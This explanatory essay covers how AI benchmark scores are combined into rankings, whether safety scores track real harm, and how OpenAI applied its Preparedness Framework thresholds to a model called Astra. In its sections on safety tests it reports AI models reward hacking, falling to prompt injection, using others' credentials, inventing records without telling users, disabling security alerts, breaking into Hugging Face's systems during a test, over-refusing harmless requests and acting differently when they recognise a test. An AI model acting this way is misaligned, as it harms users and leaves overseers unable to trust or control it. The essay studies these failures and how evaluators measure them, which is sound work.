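Zhang and Hardt treated models as candidates and tasks as voters, and measured two properties of a benchmark. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs from task to task. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that ought to be irrelevant. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), the software for these measurements, gives the examples of adding weak models and altering a metric in ways that should make no difference.

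Zhang and Hardt examined seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found that the more diverse ones were more sensitive to small changes. If all tasks ranked the models identically, adding a weak model could not change the order of the others, but a single task would then be enough. Organisers add varied tasks to capture different abilities, and when those tasks rank the models differently, small changes can alter the overall ranking. The study covers benchmarks as of 2024, but the arithmetic behind the problem has not changed.

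### When majority voting works

Gordienko and colleagues drop Arrow's first condition because real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings, so a rule only has to work for the combinations that occur. They give three patterns of rankings under which majority voting produces a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions. Two of these, the single-peaked and group-separable patterns, also require an odd number of metrics.

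| Pattern | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked | Someone can line up the models, for example by size, so that each metric has one best spot on the line and ranks models lower as they get further from it on either side |
| Group-separable | Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other |
| Distance-restricted | Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models |

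On an exam about human ageing, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 was never last on any metric, so the rankings are single-peaked when it is placed between the other two. It also beats each of them on two of the three metrics.

To find out how often majority voting works, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the models in each of 83 sets on all 57 subjects by accuracy, run time and output length. The order was consistent in 3,825 of the 4,731 cases, or 81%. When they used two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, it was consistent in 99.94% of cases. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because two nearly identical measures will usually outvote the third, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone, which needs no voting.

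The sets were also small. Sixty of the 83 were random selections of three to five models, and the largest had nine. Across all combinations of three metrics, 93% of cases with three models were single-peaked, but only 23% of those with nine were. Rankings can be consistent without any of the three patterns, but cycles have many more chances to appear on a public leaderboard with dozens of models.

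A consistent order may also depend on which questions the exam happened to include. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the questions at random for the 3,825 consistent cases, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76%.

If majority voting gives no consistent order, they suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine learning repository. Majority voting gave a full order on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model. A buyer could then choose from the shortlist by whichever metric matters most to the job.

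### Two indices in use

Two widely quoted indices combine scores rather than ranks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes one, a weighted average of nine evaluations. In version 5.0.1, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. The company calls the index more useful for comparing language models than any other metric, but warns that it may not suit every use.

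AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, is one of the tests with the largest weight, 15%. Its result is an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To put this rating on the same scale as the other scores, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. In the usual Elo system, a model with that advantage over an otherwise equal rival wins about 64% of their comparisons. A model could gain as much on the index by answering 75 more of the 1,000 hard academic questions in HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%.

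Some buyers would reject some of these exchanges. The hallucination rate, which concerns made-up answers, has a weight of 5%. A model whose rate rises by 20 percentage points loses one index point, which it can regain by scoring ten points higher on HLE-Diamond. A hospital might refuse that exchange, while a mathematician who checks every answer might accept it.

The company raised the weight for work by AI agents from 25% in January 2026 to 34% in June, when it wanted to emphasise such work. In October, with version 5.0, it renamed the category, changed its tests and returned the weight to 25%. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, records that under version 5.0 the model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, for a total of 26.0. In early October, apparently under the previous version, the company had shown 38 for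 the same model. Applying the June weights to the four new category scores gives 27.2, so most of the drop probably came from harder tests and shouldn't be read as a decline in the model.

Epoch AI does not set weights by hand. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

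where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes say little about where it stands.

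The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, but the first has a difficulty of 150 and the second 130. A model that scores 50% on the first and a model that scores 88% on the second both have an estimated capability of 150. Such comparisons help researchers follow progress over years in which one benchmark after another becomes too easy, which was an aim of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, though Epoch AI owns the index and publishes its code.

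A benchmark's influence on the index depends on how well it separates models on a single scale of ability. Scores on a test of tact with grieving users might correlate only weakly with mathematics and coding scores. The test would then get a shallow slope and hardly affect the index, however much users valued tact. Leaving the weights to statistics thus moves the value judgement to the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI, whose *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

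Epoch AI fits all the results together, so new data can slightly change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. The two models with fixed scores anchor the scale, so the ECI suits comparisons over long periods better than an average whose tests change several times a year. Equal gains in ECI are not necessarily equally useful. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

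The assumption of a single ability is open to dispute. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added human groups to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can order people and models correctly on both. A version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one.

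Part of that advantage probably comes from including people, which makes it weaker evidence of differences between models. Zhu's plain average of twelve benchmarks predicted models' scores almost as well as three factors did. The four-ability version also had little data, with results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. It needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and four of its ten runs still placed the human groups differently.

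### Profiles, chosen weights and partial orders

A publisher can avoid choosing weights by reporting the separate scores. From Mistral Large 4's profile, an office manager can see that the model is far better at knowledge work than they would expect from its total of 26.0, and a physicist can see that another model would suit them better. Raschka uses the profile to compare strengths and takes the total from Artificial Analysis. But a manager who must choose between two models still needs a way to weigh the scores, and may average them without thinking about it.

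Letting users set the weights makes that step explicit. Suppose one model scores 60 for coding and 30 for documents, while another scores 45 and 40. The first wins if coding has more than 40% of the weight. A manager who gives coding 50% and one who gives it 80% would therefore both choose the first model, much as managers who weigh errors differently could agree on a detector. They should set their weights before looking at the scores.

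Not every user knows what weights to choose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* offers separate indices for professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, agentic knowledge work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. These weights match an accountant's work better than four equal categories do, but frequency is a poor guide to importance when rare tasks matter most. An auditor may seldom encounter fraud, but missing it once could do more harm than a year of formatting errors in spreadsheets.

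A partial order ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Adding a third model can never reverse that ranking, and nobody has to justify a choice of weights. But many pairs remain unranked. If two models each had an even chance of winning each of nine independent tests, one of them would win all nine only once in 256 comparisons. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true share is higher, but closely matched models will usually each win some of the tests. A useful compromise is to rank one model above another if it wins under every set of weights that the people concerned consider reasonable.

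### Evidence for a single index

An accounting firm that wanted a single score for choosing an AI model would first have to decide what the score is for. The OECD started its index of fiscal advocacy from an agreed concept, took expert advice on the variables and weights, and then checked the index's validity and reliability statistically. The firm's partners could likewise agree on which kinds of work matter and how much worse results on one kind they would accept for better results on another.

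The firm could then test the index against its own work. Suppose it ran 20 models on a sample of past jobs and recorded how many hours its staff spent correcting each model's output. For models that weren't used to set the weights, a good index should predict those hours better than a plain average or the best single test. If it didn't, the firm would have no reason to prefer it to the simpler measure.

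For someone who only wants to follow general progress, predicting left-out benchmark scores is a fair test of the ECI, because that person wants to know whether one ability explains most results. The strictest case is the Rasch model of educational testing, in which one ability accounts for success on every question and all questions separate test-takers equally sharply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that the pattern of right and wrong answers then adds nothing to what a test-taker's total score reveals about ability. Real benchmarks can depart from this model in several ways, including by testing more than one ability.

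As with the minimum recall for detectors, the partners should first exclude any model that leaks clients' records, since in a weighted average a high spreadsheet score could offset the leak. They should also check whether the ranking changes when they drop each test in turn or vary the weights within the range they agreed. If two models swap places when coding's weight rises from 25% to 30%, the firm can treat them as tied and buy the cheaper one.

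## What a safety score shows about harm

When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, begins by conceding that such a claim is only as sound as the tests behind it, and that good tests are hard to build. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many test suites as limited indicators of safety. But the company now uses such tests to help decide whether a model is ready and which safeguards it needs.

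An accounting firm that refuses to buy any model that leaks clients' records has to rely on a test, because it needs the answer before any records leak. The firm wants to know how often the model will leak records once its staff are using it. Most safety tests measure something else, and the reader has to assume that the two are correlated.

### When a refusal is the wrong answer

On a test made up of harmful requests, the refusal rate works like a detector's recall, so a model can guarantee a perfect score by refusing everything. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that declines every such conversation scores well on refusals, but it gives a person in crisis no support and does not direct them to anyone who could help, which Anthropic counts as a failure.

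Anthropic therefore recommends measuring over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, alongside willingness to comply with harmful ones. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, treats both as failures. Measuring both is better than measuring one, but the two rates don't fully cover the self-harm case. A message from someone who says they want to die is neither a harmless request that the model should simply grant nor a harmful one that it should simply decline, so evaluators have to judge what the model says in reply.

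Anthropic tested some of its older models in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, checking whether they asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%. A worried parent would find these figures more relevant than a refusal rate. But they also depend more on the graders, since someone had to decide when an offer of help becomes overbearing.

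The grader is often another language model. Anthropic warns, according to Business Standard, that such a grader may pass a response because it includes a safety warning, even though the response also contains harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking these graders' judgments against those of human experts.

Single-prompt tests have another weakness, because people often extract harmful help gradually. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look innocent, but together they show an interest in vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has a second model play the user, and the tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

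Failing a whole conversation for one bad response can lower scores a good deal. If a model has a 2% chance of a bad response at each turn, independently of the others, it will pass 98% of single-prompt tests but only about 82% of ten-turn conversations. A patient manipulator also adapts each message to the previous answer, so the real drop could be larger.

### How likely and how bad

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. In its simplest form, this is the expected cost of decision theory:

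risk = Σ likelihood × severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for these two quantities in 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

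A model with a 95% pass rate could have produced five insults in a hundred responses, or five usable recipes for a nerve agent. Adding up severity grades helps only if the numbers reflect how much worse each level is than the one below. If one model gives ten bad responses at level 2 of a five-point scale and another gives three at level 5, adding up the levels ranks the first model as worse, by 20 to 15. But if the people affected think the five levels are as bad as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 insults, the totals are 30 and 300, and the second model is ten times worse.

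Likelihood is missing from most scores too. A benchmark contains as many prompts about each kind of harm as its makers chose to write, which may have little to do with how often users raise the subject. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Yu and colleagues apply their method to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how current models perform. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the published results don't match the formula. The paper reports 11.5 per 1,000 queries for violence and 1.2 for sexual content, but the formula gives about 1.5 and 9. The last column below uses the formula.

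| Category | Refusal rate | Queries per 1,000 | Unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7.9 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59.3 | 9,014 |

In the corrected figures, sexual content produces nearly six times as many unrefused queries as violence, because users ask for it so much more often. The refusal rates alone suggest that violence is the model's weakest area. The misprinted figures would have led a safety team to conclude that most of the exposure came from violence.

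Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, and the calculation leaves out severity. Self-harm accounts for 11 unrefused queries per million, but it would contribute as much risk as sexual content if one self-harm failure were about 820 times as bad as one sexual content failure. Many people would think a response that encourages suicide is at least that much worse than an explicit story.

The formula also has the problem with refusals, because it counts every query the model answers. A kind and sensible reply to a suicidal user adds as much to the total as a dangerous one. Benchmark prompts are also usually blunter than what people type. Some of the sexual content in WildChat, for example, may be harmless fiction, and the benchmark's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a model would refuse it. The correction is worth making because it reveals differences that the raw rates hide,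 but it gives a rough estimate of exposure.

A model with a better refusal rate can still cause more harm. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2, which could not have helped anyone design a weapon. Suppose an old model complies with 5% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and 1 in 1,000 of those answers leads to a successful attack. A new model complies with 1%, but 1 in 50 of those answers leads to a successful attack. For every million requests, the old model contributes to 50 attacks and the new one to 200, even though the new one scores better on a refusal test.

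Finally, nobody can multiply likelihood by severity for a harm that no test includes. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of the 210 benchmarks used prompts fixed in advance and covered only risks researchers knew about, while two looked for failures nobody had foreseen. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, because writing a fixed list of prompts requires some idea of what might go wrong. The benchmarks would mislead fewer readers if developers said what they had left out, but only 72 of them specified the risks they covered.

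### Whether safety is one thing

Comparing models by a single safety score makes most sense if models that do well on one safety test tend to do well on the others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked whether they do, using eight benchmarks, about 5,000 prompts and up to 192 models. Item response theory, a method from human testing, fits a curve to each question, the same kind of curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks for its Capabilities Index.

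Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used these curves to give each model an ability score on each benchmark, then looked for a few factors that could explain the scores of the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77% and fitted the data much better. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so knowing how reliably a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting whether it tells the truth. A hospital that chose a model for its strictness might get one that readily repeats medical myths.

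Models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). Averaging can hide this tradeoff, since five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests in each of the five and answers 90% of the harmless ones averages 81.7% over the six. A model that refuses everything, including the harmless requests, would be useless but would average 83.3%.

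The names of the other two factors may be misleading. One factor groups Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, with TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. The other, contextual harm, consists of AdvBench, another refusal test, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that searches for set phrases, which may partly explain why they are grouped together. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared label did.

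*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether even one safety benchmark measures a single thing. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from the makers of HELM, averages five benchmarks into one score, and the paper audits the four that seem to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item, so the results barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still showed clear differences between them.

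HarmBench mixes very different requests. About a quarter of its 400 prompts ask for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book, and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that helped with every chemical and biological request but refused everything else would score about 86%. By that score, it would rank as safer than a model that reproduced every copyrighted text and refused everything else, which would score about 75%.

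Stewart and colleagues tested whether real models differ in this way by trying to predict which of 398 prompts each of 81 AI models would pass. If a general tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per AI model should predict them about as well as several. Their standard statistical model, which used one number, had a log loss of 0.470 on held-out results (lower is better). A statistical model with separate numbers for direct requests, requests set within a longer scenario, and copyright had a log loss of 0.258.

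That comparison overstates the case. A more flexible curve, still with one number per model, reached 0.322, so about 70% of the improvement didn't require any extra abilities. But the remaining gap is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the conclusion that HarmBench measures more than one tendency seems sound for these 81 models.

The researchers also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability and found prompts on which they behaved differently. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models by refusal ability on the same kind of request. A buyer who compares only overall scores could therefore miss that one company's models are stricter about some subjects and more lenient about others.

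These results complicate the three-factor study, which assigned each model a single ability on HarmBench. The study's version of HarmBench had 296 prompts, about the number left without the copyright requests, so it may have been less mixed.

### When a safety score measures general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with a summary of the same models' general capabilities, and found that the two rose together on many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore build a larger model, see its safety scores rise with its general capabilities, and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They proposed that safety research should aim at properties that are empirically separable from general capability.

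Desai and colleagues found that BBQ rankings agree better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, which supports the concern that safety scores reflect general ability for at least one prominent benchmark. The 2026 studies of refusal show that even safety scores that do not simply reflect general ability may not reflect a single kind of safety.

A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates with capability. Anthropic's definition of a safety test covers requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A more knowledgeable model will give the wrong dose less often, which can spare patients an overdose. But this doesn't show that the model is also better at refusing to help a poisoner, and the same knowledge would make it more useful to him.

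### Different hazards, different leaders

Most public data on model safety comes from the models' developers. The AI safety startup Gray Swan has launched an independent alternative, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and focuses on models working as agents. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes the tracker's results for two hazards. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

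OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models resisted prompt injection best. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The worst result was 94.3%, for an Nvidia model that anyone can download.

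Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on reward hacking. If Gray Swan tested every model on both hazards, Gemini 4 Argon ranked eighth at best on reward hacking and first on the other hazard, while GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on reward hacking and third at best on the other. A company whose agents read e-mail from strangers has reason to start with Gemini 4 Argon, while one whose agents write and check their own software has reason to start with GPT-6.2 Astra. If both companies followed an overall safety ranking, at least one would start with the wrong model.

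Anthropic's models were close behind the leaders on both hazards, so the two don't simply trade off against each other. Some differences between models are also too large for any reasonable weighting of the hazards to reverse. A model that attackers compromise 94% of the time is a poor choice for reading e-mail from strangers, even if it reports its work honestly.

The rates depend on how hard the attackers try. If each attempt on Gemini 4 Argon had the same chance of success, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts would imply about 21% within 150. Real attempts are not independent, and some of the scenarios may be impossible to break. But the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a low rate after a few attempts is limited evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

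Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's models did badly on both hazards, which is mildly reassuring about the tracker's independence. Even so, a model's place on the tracker reflects only how it performed on tests.

### What an imperfect score is good for

Developers who defend safety scores rarely claim that a score equals a level of harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests as a way to track known problems from one model to the next and to notice regressions, where a new model does worse than an old one. A test can do this without including every danger or matching the mix of requests in real life. If a new version exceeds its permissions in scenarios where the old one did not, the developer has good reason to investigate before release.

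Fixed tests also allow comparisons that looser methods cannot provide. In an analysis of how developers test for biological risk, Epoch AI wrote that automatically graded question sets are the only type of evaluation that is easy to compare numerically over time and between companies, but that they quickly become too easy and have uncertain implications for the actual risk. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Such an exchange makes it harder for a developer to look good by choosing convenient tests, to the extent that the other company's tests differ from its own.

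Developers can improve the tests as they learn. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a discovery reveals a gap in the fixed tests, the company builds a new test. OpenAI also monitors its models as they do real work inside the company, which has revealed behaviour that someone writing test prompts might never have thought of. In one incident, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

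Better prompts will not help much if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined a simple version of this problem by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. When a model was this cautious on only some prompts, its results often formed an unlikely pattern, such as passing hard items and failing easy ones. A statistical check caught at least 80% of these cases but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that is equally cautious throughout leaves no such pattern, so detecting it requires earlier results for comparison. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour might also be harder to detect than one following an instruction.

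OpenAI has the most direct evidence that test results carry over to deployment. It compared how often models respected warnings in a test and in comparable situations in deployment. Models that scored better on the test tended to do better in deployment. However, models that often reasoned about what the test was looking for respected warnings more often in deployment than in the test. This surprised the researchers, who expected models to behave better under observation.

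This resembles the ImageNet result, in which the scores changed but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. It gives some support to the claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor", at least for this one behaviour. OpenAI did not report in its post how many models it compared or how strong the tendency was, and it was studying its own tests. Whether a model respects warnings is also only an indirect measure of harm, because ignoring a warning may have no consequences or may delete a customer's records.

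### What would connect scores to harm

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, an outside evaluator at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. He finds it very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

A company could run an experiment to test whether a safety score predicts common harms. It would take two models with different scores, both good enough to release, and send each a random half of its ordinary conversations, so that the users and requests were similar. Reviewers who did not know which model had answered would look for cases where it helped a fraudster or failed someone in crisis. If the higher-scoring model caused less harm, and the same held for several other pairs, people would have good grounds for treating the score as evidence of safety against those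 harms. If the scores did not predict the harm, the company should stop calling the higher-scoring model safer.

Such an experiment has to be large. If one model causes serious harm in two conversations per million and the other in one, the company would need about 24 million conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest developers have enough users for that, but no team of reviewers could read that many conversations.

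Automated monitoring can narrow the search for harmful conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to sort through about 13 false alarms for every correct flag.

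Under this method, a model that fails to identify why a request is dangerous may both answer it and report nothing wrong. It would then appear safer than a model that is better at detecting danger and reports its own failures. A fair comparison would apply the same outside monitor to both models and have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Much of the harm happens after the conversation ends, so even a perfect reading of the transcripts would miss it. A transcript can show that a model refused to talk to a suicidal user, but not what the user did next. To measure it, researchers would need to follow up with volunteers or compare conversations with reports of fraud and injury. Both methods would require users' consent and strong privacy protection.

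The worst harms, such as epidemics, are too rare for researchers to compare models by counting them, and a year without one is little evidence about a danger that might come once in a century. Researchers can instead test some of the steps that lead to such a harm, for example whether a model helps novices do better at a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. If a safety score predicted the results of such trials, researchers would have more reason to treat it as a measure of the risk than they have with a refusal rate. They would still have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely a skilled novice would be to carry out an actual attack.

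## When a score may decide whether a system is released

Researchers cannot compare models' safety by counting epidemics, so when developers decide whether to release a model, they test it for abilities that would make an epidemic possible. Twelve companies have published frameworks for this testing since a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly include the frameworks in their reporting requirements.

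OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI may release a High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

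A company can still release a system that crosses a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards are good enough. Disagreements about such a decision may be about what the tests measure, where the threshold should be, or who has to prove what.

### What the tests measure and where the line lies

OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI believes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of these tests for the model it released in September.

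| Test | Indicative threshold | Source of the threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

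The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which can hide what they are able to answer. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra got 38 right, and OpenAI counted another 16 as successes because the model had refused or given only a partial answer. This brought the total to 54, above the threshold of 48. The rule tends to overstate the danger because it counts questions the model might have got wrong as successes.

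Comparing Astra with experts shows whether it can answer hard questions, but the risk depends on how many novices would succeed with its help. OpenAI could have set the threshold at the 60th or the 95th percentile instead, and no one could have shown from the scores that this choice was mistaken. Astra did so much better than most experts on the virology test that the exact percentile hardly matters there, but a lower threshold might have changed the result on the published protocols.

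For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how well altered viral shells package their contents. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. OpenAI based the thresholds on expert advice and internal discussion, and for three of the tests it surveyed 14 outside experts. It acknowledges in the system card that these three thresholds were difficult to set.

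### Who has to prove what

OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that it was. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, though two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI also acknowledged that laboratory studies with novices might change its conclusion.

For cyberattacks, the burden of proof shifted within a month. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met it.

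A company can be justified in taking precautions when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, even if no test shows that it is. As with the cut-off for flagging a prompt, the right point to act depends on how bad each error would be. If leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards is 99 times as bad as imposing them on a harmless one, the company should impose them once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Waiting until it is 95% sure makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as missing ones. Few people would accept that ratio when the danger is an attack on a hospital or power station. Setting the burden of proof therefore also involves inductive risk.

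The evidence for the September finding came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, which runs website code in Chrome. But Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

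OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a build of the browser in 29 hours. The experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

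The outside testers at the security company Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of their 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and the testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also few examples of "many" critical systems. A sceptic could reasonably have called the case for Critical unproven. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, which is sensible if a missed danger would be much worse than extra safeguards.

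The company was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. It concluded from low scores on four prediction tests that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical, even though Astra's system card describes all such scores as a lower bound on what a model can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, ran a test on evading biosecurity screening using a version of the model without the usual refusals. The model produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit, though reviewers doubted whether the method would work in practice. This result is a reason to ask whether the four prediction tests covered enough of the danger, though it doesn't show that Astra was Critical.

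### What a Critical rating stopped

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might be Critical.

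In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused many Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements. Smaller-scale work then continued, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August.

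Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra "reached" the Critical level. If it reached that level when OpenAI could not rule out the capability, all further development should have stopped on 7 August until the company had specified the safeguards. If only a positive finding counts, the promise took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI announced the finding and described the safeguards in the same post. The second reading fits the framework's wording better, since the framework requires extra safeguards but no halt for a model that is only forecast to become Critical. But on that reading, the halt began only when the safeguards were ready, so it couldn't stop any work.

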